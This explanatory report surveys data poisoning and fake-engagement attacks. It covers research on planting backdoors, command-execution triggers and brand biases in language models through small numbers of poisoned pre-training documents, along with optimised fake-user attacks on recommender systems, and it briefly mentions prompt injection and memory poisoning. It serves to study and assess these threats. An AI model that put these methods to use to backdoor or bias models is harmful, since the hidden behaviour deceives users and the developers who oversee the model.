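# Data poisoning and fake engagement as competitive attacks on machine learning systems

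## What poisoning and fake engagement are, and what a rival gains from them

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker adds, alters or relabels some of that data so that the trained model behaves differently. Fake engagement is a related practice in which automated accounts or paid people produce clicks, views, likes, ratings or reports to mislead a system that uses these engagement signals to rank items or to learn. Both are possible because the operators of these systems collect much of their data from strangers, who may include competitors.

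The first poisoning attacks in the research literature, from 2006 and 2008, targeted computer worm detectors and spam filters. Poisoning is now part of a field called adversarial machine learning, for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a common vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of that vocabulary.

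### Where outsiders supply the data

Developers train a chatbot's language model in stages to answer questions such as which hiking boots suit wide feet. In pre-training, they gather a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts well which word or word fragment comes next. If many pages praise one brand's wide fittings, the model becomes more likely to name that brand when completing a sentence about wide boots. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In the pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues use as their example, people write a small set of ideal answers for the model to imitate, and other people compare alternative answers. Developers use those comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then train the assistant further to produce answers that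 score well.

Anyone who can publish a web page can supply pre-training text. Post-training data comes from fewer sources: hired writers and raters, published collections of example conversations, and ordinary users if the developer trains on their feedback. Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that these smaller, more focused datasets are easier to influence. Each false example does have more effect in a small dataset, but an outsider also has fewer ways to insert one.

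A recommender system uses past behaviour to choose which items to show a user. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic form of its data as a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Each cell holds a rating, say from 1 to 5, or a zero if the user has not rated the item. One widely deployed method works out how similar items are from their ratings, uses the similarities to predict the missing ratings, and recommends the items with the highest predictions. If shoppers who like a certain kettle also tend to like a certain toaster, the system will show the toaster to the next person who rates the kettle highly. An attacker can exploit this by creating fake accounts that give five stars to both the kettle and an unrelated blender. The two items' ratings become more similar, and with enough fake accounts, genuine kettle buyers start to see the blender. The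 attacker doesn't need to break into the system, because anyone can register and rate items.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write this down as two nested optimisation problems. Call the genuine data D and the attacker's data M. The platform picks the parameters θ* that minimise its recommendation error on everything it holds:

θ* = arg min L_rec(D, M)

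The attacker picks M so that the model with parameters θ* scores as high as possible on the attacker's own measure, for instance the rank of the blender. The attacker can influence θ* only through the platform's own training on M. Since outsiders can rarely see the platform's model, the attacker can train a substitute and design M against that. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that an attack built on one neural network design also worked on recommenders with other designs, so keeping the exact model secret gives a platform limited protection.

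### Data poisoning and its three aims

The NIST taxonomy defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It separates this from model poisoning, in which the adversary changes the model's parameters directly. Model poisoning is a risk when a firm builds on a model that somebody else trained, but someone who only writes web pages or holds shop accounts does not have the access it requires.

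An attacker may want to degrade a model's overall performance, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning. In the 2008 work on spam filters, researchers trained a filter on spam full of words that also appear in ordinary mail. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and flagged more legitimate messages. Operators can usually detect this kind of damage because their routine accuracy measurements fall.

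Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on only a few chosen inputs. A competitor might want a shopping assistant to answer badly only when asked about one product. The assistant's average score over thousands of test questions would barely change, which is partly why the taxonomy calls these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". A variant targets a group of inputs that share some feature, such as every customer of a certain kind.

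A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, phrase or visual pattern. In BadNets, the first published example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they chose. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the chosen class, and then assigned any image containing the patch to that class. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones they cover that require control of both the training data and the later input, because somebody has to present the trigger. With a language model, the attacker may not need to control the input, because customers will type the trigger themselves if it is a product name. Such a backdoor is hard to distinguish from a targeted error. Vassilev and colleagues classify one attack as targeted poisoning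 even though it depends on a trigger phrase in the query, which makes the model summarise badly.

It also matters whether the attacker controls the labels, because backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned samples without that control. Outsiders can upload files to a malware-scanning service, for example, but antivirus engines decide which files count as malicious. A fake shopper does control the label, which is the star rating they give.

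### When fake engagement is poisoning, and what is neither

Fake engagement counts as data poisoning only if the system trains on it. Suppose an online shop has one shelf of "most viewed today" and another of "recommended for you". A thousand fake views lift an item on the most-viewed shelf at once, because that shelf ranks items by view count. If the shop deletes the views, the item drops back. The recommended shelf may not change until the shop next trains its model on the viewing log. Once that training has changed the model's parameters, closing the fake accounts does not undo the change, and the shop has to retrain the model without the fake views. An outsider often cannot tell which mechanism a platform uses, or how often it retrains. Frequent retraining removes old false data sooner but also takes in new false data sooner. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list were attacks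 on a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept updating on what outsiders sent them.

Three other forms of manipulation produce similar symptoms while leaving the trained model as it was.

| Route | What the attacker supplies | What changes | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, labels, ratings or clicks that the developer trains on | The model's parameters | When the developer retrains without the false data |
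| Live ranking | Views, likes, ratings or reports | A count or a position in a list | When the platform removes the signals or they expire |
| Retrieval | A document that the system fetches when a user asks | The text the model works from in that answer | When the system stops fetching the document |
| Assistant memory | An instruction that the assistant stores | The notes it reads in later conversations | When someone deletes the note |
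| Input to a finished model | An altered image, file or message | The output for that input | With the next unaltered input |

Attacks on retrieval are the easiest of these to confuse with poisoning. Many assistants look up web pages or company documents when asked a question and use them to answer it. The NIST taxonomy treats control over such documents ("resource control") as a separate capability from control over training data. A planted document may contain hidden instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection, which works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Or it may contain only a dishonest product comparison.

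Writers do not always limit "poisoning" to training data. Vassilev and colleagues themselves use "knowledge base poisoning" when the false document is in a retrieval collection, and Hershkovitz counts manipulation of upstream knowledge repositories as data poisoning. This wider definition covers many more cases. The same web page can also reach a system by both routes, since an assistant may fetch it this week and a developer may scrape it into a training set next year.

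An instruction planted in an assistant's memory lasts longer than poisoned retrieval content but not as long as the effects of poisoned training data. It persists after the conversation ends, but normally affects only the user or organisation the memory belongs to. Altering inputs to a finished model, which the taxonomy calls evasion, has the shortest-lived effect. A familiar example is a stop sign altered so that a vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign.

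### Four things a competitor can want

The resources an attack requires depend on the access it needs and on the attack budget, which is the number of documents, accounts or actions the attacker can supply. For recommenders, the budget has two parts, the number of fake users and the number of items each may interact with. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) limits both. Jia and colleagues limit only the number of fake users and let each rate any number of items, because they consider registering and maintaining accounts to be the part that takes resources.

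The simplest aim is to promote one's own item. A promotion attack on a recommender needs only the access every customer has, and the attacker can also study the ratings on sites such as Amazon and Yelp because they are public. Resources limit the attacker more than access does. *IndirectAD* (2025) acknowledges that many researchers doubt such attacks are practical because of the resources they need, so it tests promotion with poisoning ratios of only 0.1% and 0.05%. Even these small ratios can mean many accounts, since 0.1% is 1,000 on a service with a million users and a million on a service with a billion. On a live ranking, the attacker needs only enough signals to pass the items above its own, so promoting an item takes fewer signals in an obscure category than in a popular one.

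An attacker can demote a rival's item without giving it bad ratings, because a recommendation list has a fixed length and an item falls off it once enough others rank higher. Both *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* and *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* use this argument to justify studying promotion alone. But promoting other items is only a rough substitute for attacking the rival's item directly. To push a product from first place off a list of ten, the attacker must raise ten other items above it, whereas a product in tenth place needs only one. This method therefore takes the most work against the rivals most worth attacking, and it gives third parties free promotion. It also doesn't change a displayed star average or the text of reviews, so to affect those the attacker has to act on the rival's item directly.

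A competitor that builds models may instead want to damage a rival's model. Wang and colleagues state that a platform's competitors are often behind attacks meant to degrade its recommendations as a whole, while individual vendors typically promote or demote particular items. This fits the incentives, but they cite no incident to support it. The competitor needs a way to get data into the rival's training set. It could use pages the rival's crawler collects, accounts on the rival's service, or a place among its raters. If the rival copies the competitor's data or trains on its model's outputs (distillation), the competitor could also use its own product. Degrading a model broadly can take a large share of false data, at least with crude methods such as flipping labels. A narrow change may take far less. In pre-training experiments by the AI company Anthropic and partners, 250 documents were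 enough to plant a simple backdoor. But a narrow change has commercial value only if it affects answers that customers care about, so the easiest attack to carry out may not benefit the competitor.

An attacker can also get the platform to remove a rival's item or suspend the seller, either by filing false reports against the item or by directing obviously fake engagement at it. This takes only ordinary accounts and enough activity to trigger enforcement, though platforms generally don't disclose that threshold. Unlike a promotion attack, which fails when the platform detects the fake accounts, this attack can depend on detection, provided that the platform blames the rival for the fake engagement. Stricter filtering may therefore make the attack easier, unless the platform discards suspicious signals without penalising the item that received them. The attack becomes data poisoning only if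 the platform also trains its enforcement models on the false reports.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled experiments show what is possible under stated conditions. Researchers train a system with and without the false data and compare the results, which leaves little doubt about what caused the difference. Their weakness is that the setting is artificial. *IndirectAD*, for example, uses public benchmark datasets, where no fraud team deletes accounts halfway through the attack. Field tests avoid this problem because they take place on live platforms, where researchers can buy fake engagement for items they control and count how much of it survives. These tests show what is feasible at a given price and date, but they seldom show whether the surviving engagement changed a trained model, because only the platform can see that.

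Documented cases show that such attacks have happened, but they are a poor guide to how often, since an attack that nobody notices leaves no case behind and a firm that accuses a rival has an interest in being believed. Even careful overviews contain mixed assessments. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world, yet also observe that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used in training. Hershkovitz describes attacks on the training stages of deployed language models as "largely theoretical" but in the same memorandum calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". These statements are compatible if one distinguishes planting false data from changing a model with it. Placing the data where a developer may collect it can be cheap, but there is much less public evidence that such data has changed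 a deployed model in the attacker's favour.

A proof can guarantee protection even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Jia and colleagues call a recommender (e, r)-provably robust for a user if at least r of the items it would normally recommend stay on the list when an attacker adds up to e fake users, whatever ratings those users give. They assume the attacker knows every genuine rating and the algorithm itself, so the protection does not depend on secrecy. The guarantee does not cover more than e fake users, nor does it apply to a live view count or a retrieved web page. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the most widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that underpin modern cryptography.

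## Training experiments on how much false text changes a language model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training text. Under that assumption, large models look well protected because developers train them on more text, so an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. A share of 0.1% is 12 million tokens (words or word fragments) in a corpus of 12 billion, but 260 million in a corpus of 260 billion. The 2025 experiments instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the corpus grew.

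### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study that found it makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They ran each of the 24 set-ups three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

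Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns from them produces gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this behaviour, known as a denial-of-service backdoor, partly because they could measure it during pre-training, without first turning the model into an assistant.

Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how improbable a piece of text is according to a model. For T tokens x₁ to x_T it is

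perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) )

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 50 tokens. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than coherent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text visibly breaks down at about that point.

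The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Anthropic's published training curves show that, with 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model ended with the weakest backdoor. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the 7-billion and 13-billion models. If dilution protected models, the smallest model would have had the strongest backdoor, because the poisoned share of its training data was more than 20 times that of the 13-billion model. With 500 documents, the final rise in perplexity was between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes.

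The same curves help explain why 100 poisoned documents failed. In the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity after the trigger began to climb only once training had passed about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so a run with 100 ended just too soon. The threshold for this backdoor therefore lies between 100 and 250, and the headline figure of 250 is the lowest number tested that worked.

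Souly and colleagues report that their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and totaled 420,000, or 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The same text is about 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model.

### Why the number of documents might matter more than their share

Each pre-training update makes the text the model was just trained on slightly more probable. A poisoned document, in which gibberish follows the trigger, therefore makes gibberish after the trigger more probable. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to reverse this directly. Adding clean text spaces the poisoned documents further apart, and it can still weaken the association because every update changes parameters that serve many purposes. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer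 examples, which would offset some of the dilution.

In the main comparison, the corpus and the model grow together, so either explanation could account for the results. The runs on half and twice the usual amount of text help separate the two explanations, because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold while holding model size fixed. In those runs, too, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

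The team then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training from the halfway point with poisoned examples that switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often. Training software groups examples into batches and updates the parameters once per batch. When the researchers packed more poisoned examples into each poisoned batch, however, the model needed more of them to learn the switch. They suggest that the effect depends on the number of successive updates that include some poison.

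If they are right, the number of documents is a proxy for the number of poisoned updates. Anthropic wrote that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into a corpus could simply make the page longer, but on this view a longer page would help only if the developer's software split it across many batches.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the full set grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch language, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the full set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

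They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, where n is the size of the set, β the number of poisoned examples and s the success rate:

s = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for β gives

β = ln[ ln(1/s) / ln(n/2) ] / ln 0.9

In the formula, β depends on set size only through the logarithm of a logarithm, so a hundredfold increase from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the β required for 80% success by about 17%. The formula as printed gives a β of 32 to 37, but the experiments needed 50 to 90, so the ratio is more useful than the absolute values. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update and which an outsider usually doesn't know, had a larger effect than set size. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 at the highest rate they tried to 90 at the lowest.

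General damage to a model is a case where researchers measure the effect by share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned models alongside matching clean ones and compared how well they predicted clean text. They write ε for the share of poisoned tokens and Δ for the relative increase in perplexity, and found approximately

Δ ≈ C ε^a

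where the exponent a was not a whole number. This surprised them for a mathematical reason. A fully trained model sits near the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. If poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, the loss rises in proportion to ε², so halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter. They prove that a smooth model of this kind cannot produce a fractional exponent, and then construct one that can, in which rare examples carry much of the useful signal. In the real training runs, both C and a drifted with model size and with the length of training, so the formula does not give a fixed price for a given amount of damage.

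Halder and colleagues' law is compatible with the 250-document result. Almost no clean text contains a backdoor's rare trigger, so little of it counteracts the poison, whereas all the clean text counteracts false text meant to make a model worse at everything. Halder and colleagues also used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do. A firm that wants to degrade a rival's model in general should therefore expect to need more false text the larger the rival's corpus is.

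It is less certain whether the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor stays constant at larger scales. The largest corpus in the experiments held 260 billion tokens, but developers now train on trillions, and a corpus of ten trillion would be almost forty times as large. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

### What later training removes

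Developers train a model further before customers use it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor persists through realistic post-training. They did continue training the language-switching Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates, and the backdoor weakened slowly. It faded at different speeds in models that had all switched language almost every time the trigger appeared, depending on how the team had spread the poison across batches. In one series, the model stopped responding to phrases that merely resembled the trigger sooner than it stopped responding to the trigger itself, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

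More direct training worked better. The researchers wrote examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 to 100 of these substantially reduced the backdoor's success rate, which fell below 30% with 100 examples. Longer training brought the rate close to zero in Pythia. This was an easy test for the defender because the examples targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who did not know about the backdoor would have no reason to write them.

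Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already put poisoned models through a more ordinary post-training pipeline. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning on good answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses comparisons between answers without a separate reward model.

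The gibberish backdoor persisted through both stages and affected up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. A backdoor that made the model repeat confidential text from its instructions also persisted, and in models above 1 billion parameters it leaked more text than a handwritten extraction request got from clean models. A preference for one product over another, which needed no trigger, persisted as well. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not persist, although the trigger often made the model's answers incoherent. This is probably because safety training directly counters the planted behaviour by teaching the model to refuse many harmful requests.

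Zhang and colleagues tested lower doses only for the gibberish attack, which had worked best. It clearly persisted at 0.001% of the corpus, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. The 420,000 tokens in 250 of Souly's documents fall between these amounts. Because every model was trained on a corpus of the same size, the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the corpus changed together, so the experiment cannot show which one matters.

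The most harmful behaviour tested so far in this way, running a command of the attacker's choosing, needed far more text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted it in agents, which are language models that carry out commands on a user's computer. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then gave them full, clean post-training, including reinforcement learning on practical tasks.

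At a share of 0.1%, the backdoor persisted. When the trigger was text that could plausibly occur in a user's request, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and in 50.9% of single attempts. For a trigger made of rare characters, the corresponding figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. How the poisoned documents were written also mattered. When the researchers expressed the same association in a different form, the 92.7% figure fell to 3.2%. Much of an attack's success therefore depends on factors other than the number of poisoned documents or tokens.

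With 250 documents, none of the five models that Hu and colleagues trained ever produced the command after post-training. With 2,500 documents, the models produced it on at most 1.4% of prompts in the main tests. The runs with 50,000 documents and the rare-character trigger are hard to interpret:

| Model size | Share of corpus | Prompts on which the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
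| 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The results differ between rows even though the number of documents is the same. They do not follow the share of documents either, since the model with the largest share did worst. Each figure comes from a single run, and three identical runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at the 0.1% dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. These experiments show that 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour, but they do not refute the claim that a near-constant number is enough. They also do not show what happens above 13 billion parameters, since the models were smaller than the largest ones that Souly and colleagues trained.

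### From gibberish to a bias against a rival's product

Most competitors would gain little from making a rival's model produce gibberish after a rare marker, because no customer will type the marker. But a publisher that wants to keep a rival's assistant from using its web pages could put the marker on each page, so that the assistant produces gibberish when it retrieves one. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a form of copyright protection.

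An attacker could instead try to use the name of a rival's product as the trigger. The argument that a small, constant number of documents is enough would then be much weaker, because the clean corpus may contain that name thousands of times, followed by ordinary sentences. Even if the attack worked, customers would probably blame the assistant for the gibberish, not the product. A competitor would gain more by giving the model a lasting preference that affects every comparison between the two products and looks like an ordinary opinion.

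A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* gives some evidence on false claims that need no trigger. Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data. According to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Results for false medical statements may not apply to brand preferences, and the study does not show what effect the same amount of misinformation would have in a larger corpus.

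Zhang and colleagues measured brand preferences directly. They drew up 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and randomly chose one product in each pair to favour. For each pair they wrote 50 questions, used 40 in the poisoned text and kept 10 for testing. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to an answer favouring the chosen product and an answer favouring the other. After both stages of post-training, the poisoned models favoured the chosen products more often than clean models did. They tested only one amount of poisoned text, 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens.

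So far, one study has directly measured how such a bias depends on the dose, though only in small models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained separate sets of models for three of the same company pairs: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They used models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and doses of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. The test was again whether a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A clean model did so in slightly more than half of cases.

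Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so one can estimate roughly how much of it was poisoned. The table shows the change in the score, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | Share of corpus | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
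| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the amount of poison predicts the bias fairly well. The 65-million-parameter and 709-million-parameter models were trained on similar amounts of poison and their bias shifted by similar amounts, although poison's share of the training data differed tenfold. This is some evidence that even a brand bias depends more on the quantity of false text than on its share. That is a little surprising, because a larger corpus also contains more genuine text about Boeing and Airbus. Perhaps larger models make up for this by learning more from each false example, as Souly and colleagues propose for backdoors.

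Fine-tuning removed most of the bias, and it removed more in the larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift at the highest dose, while the 709-million and 1.3-billion models kept less than 15%. In the 1.3-billion model, using a hundred times as much poison raised the remaining bias only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. Differences this small may be noise, since the 709-million model shifted less at the highest dose than at either of the lower ones. When the researchers removed labels such as "Q" and "A" from the poison to make it look more like natural text, no measurable bias remained in the 1.3-billion model.

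This fading with size contrasts with Hu and colleagues' finding that larger models were more likely to carry out the planted command after post-training. It also fits poorly with the lasting product bias that Zhang and colleagues found in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues used different training text, fine-tuning data and a different range of products from Graf and colleagues, and neither group isolated the cause. Both groups measured how models chose between two prepared answers, so their results do not show how often an assistant would recommend the product when a customer simply asks which car to buy.

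The doses were large even for small models. The false question-and-answer comments that Graf and colleagues used averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, the lowest dose for the 1.3-billion-parameter model equals about 10,000 comments reaching the training set, and the highest about a million. All of them repeated the same 40 texts, so a developer's filters might remove them.

Post-training can also change a model's brand recommendations when nobody has planted anything. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compared the brand a model names first in a category with the brand it recommends, across 102 models and 42 categories. Models typically named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand but recommended Brooks. The two answers differed in 26 of the 42 categories. In three open training pipelines, pre-training had already linked the recommended brands with advice,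 which suggests that a competitor's text at that stage could matter. But DPO then moved the recommendations by 11 to 24 points, even though the preference data contained almost no brands. Parikh suspects the cause is the AI judges that decide which answers are better. These shifts are of the same order as the largest biases that Graf and colleagues planted before fine-tuning, though the two scores measure different things. Post-training, which an attacker cannot see, may therefore strengthen or cancel a preference planted in pre-training text.

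## Simulated fake users against recommender systems and feedback-trained models

A competitor can use fake accounts to put ratings straight into the data a recommender system learns from, without having to get false text through several stages of training. Researchers have simulated such attacks since 2004 by adding invented users' ratings to real ones, training a recommender on the mixture and checking which items it recommends.

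### How a fake rating changes what real users see

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, attacked a widely deployed method called matrix factorisation. It describes each user u by a list of numbers, x_u, and each item i by a list of the same length, y_i (64 numbers in their experiments). To predict a rating, the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, written x_u · y_i. Training looks for the lists that minimise

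Σ (r_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ ( Σ ‖x_u‖² + Σ ‖y_i‖² )

The first sum measures the prediction errors over all the ratings r_ui that users have given. The second part penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting the quirks of a few ratings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system then recommends to each user the N unrated items with the highest predictions.

Fake ratings count in the first sum just as real ones do. When fake users give the highest rating to both a kettle and an unrelated blender, training can reduce the error by making the two items' lists more alike.

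The attacker's task is to choose the fake ratings R̂ that solve

max HR_t(θ*) over R̂, where θ* = arg min [ L(R, θ) + L(R̂, θ) ] over θ

Here R stands for the real ratings, θ for all the model's parameters and L for the training error. θ* is the platform's model after training on real and fake ratings together. HR_t is the hit ratio of the target item t, the share of real users whose recommendation list contains it. The attacker controls at most m fake users, and each may rate the target and up to n other items. This is Wang and colleagues' general two-level problem with the hit ratio as the attacker's measure.

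Solving it exactly is impractical. Ratings are whole numbers, and the hit ratio changes only when the target enters or leaves somebody's list, so the attacker can't improve a fake profile by following a smooth slope. Every trial would also require training the model again. Fang and colleagues therefore allowed fractional ratings, replaced the hit ratio with a smooth penalty for items that outrank the target, and built the fake users one at a time. To avoid retraining, they estimated how an item's list of numbers moves when a fake user slightly changes its rating w of that item:

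∂y_i/∂w = ( λI + Σ x_u x_uᵀ + z zᵀ )⁻¹ z

In this formula, z is the fake user's list, I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over the users who have rated the item. Each genuine rating makes the matrix in brackets larger and its inverse smaller, so one fake rating moves an obscure item much further than a popular one. The total number of users on the platform doesn't appear in the formula.

### From hand-made profiles to optimised ones

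The first attackers in this literature filled in fake profiles by a fixed recipe rather than by optimisation. Researchers call this a shilling attack, after the shill who poses as an eager customer. The recipes below all give the target item the highest possible rating but differ in which other items the fake user rates.

| Profile | Other items rated | Ratings given to them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chosen at random | Close to the average of all ratings |
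| Average | Chosen at random | Close to each item's own average |
| Bandwagon | Popular items, plus some at random | Top marks for the popular items |
| Sampling | Those that a real user rated | The real user's ratings |

An attacker needs almost no information to build a random profile. An average profile requires the mean rating of every chosen item, and a sampling profile requires the histories of real users.

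Fang and colleagues tested an optimised attack under favourable conditions, in which the attacker knew all the ratings and the exact model. On a Yelp dataset with 11,534 users, adding about 58 fake users (0.5% of the number of real users) raised the average hit ratio of randomly chosen items in ten-item recommendation lists from 0.15% to 22.6%. Adding 5% raised it to 68%.

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* extended the approach to neural networks in 2021. The researchers trained a copy of the recommender to favour the target, then used its predictions to choose the other items each fake user rated. The optimised attack's advantage over hand-made profiles on the same system varied a lot. On MovieLens 1M, a set of about a million film ratings, 5% fake users raised the hit ratio from 0.17% to 0.99% with the optimised attack and to 0.80% with hand-made bandwagon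 profiles. For unpopular films in a smaller MovieLens set, the optimised attack reached 2.06%, compared with 0.25% for the best hand-made profile.

The hit ratios in the two papers can't sensibly be compared. Both papers tested an attack that Li and colleagues had published in 2016. With 5% fake users, it put random items on the lists of 57% to 64% of users in the 2020 experiments, but of only 0.6% to 2.1% in the 2021 experiments. Li and colleagues had designed the attack for matrix factorisation, so it was at a disadvantage against a neural network, and the datasets also differed. A hit ratio therefore reflects the choice of recommender and data at least as much as the quality of the attack, so comparisons within a single experiment are safer.

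### IndirectAD and the detour through a second item

*IndirectAD* studies how few fake users an attacker needs. According to its introduction, earlier attacks needed fake users numbering more than 1% of a platform's users. That figure is too high as a general rule, since Fang and colleagues had already reached a hit ratio of 6.4% on Yelp with 0.3% fake users, though with full knowledge of the system. The attacker in *IndirectAD* does not know which recommender the platform uses and sees only part of its data.

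The method uses an intermediate item, which the paper calls a "trigger item". Suppose a publisher wants to push a gardening manual to readers of crime fiction. Few signals in the data connect the two, so a direct attack is difficult. The attacker instead picks a book that is easier to get recommended to these readers, perhaps a thriller, and creates fake users who have bought both the thriller and the manual. The recommender learns to associate the two books, so whatever makes it recommend the thriller also makes it more likely to recommend the manual.

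To find the intermediate item, the researchers simulated one round of attack on behalf of each candidate and kept the one whose promotion improved most. They then optimised the fake profiles against a combined loss:

L = α L_target + (1 − α) L_intermediate

They set α to 0.5, but varying it from 0.1 to 0.9 only moved the hit ratio between 0.95% and 1.04%. The choice of item had a larger effect: picking it by its existing popularity with the target readers gave a hit ratio of 0.53%, compared with 1.14% for the full method.

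The team tested three recommenders on four public datasets. One recommender used a form of matrix factorisation for clicks and purchases, and the other two were neural networks. To imitate an attacker working from old data, the researchers designed all the fake profiles against the matrix factorisation model using half of each dataset, then trained the recommenders on the full dataset. The table shows the hit ratios for lists of 20 under matrix factorisation, with fake users at 0.1% of the half that the attacker saw. Tang, Wen and Wang published the earlier attack in 2020.

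| Dataset | Real users | Fake users | No attack | Earlier attack | *IndirectAD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 21,965 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon Arts | 19,008 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam (games) | 31,971 | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

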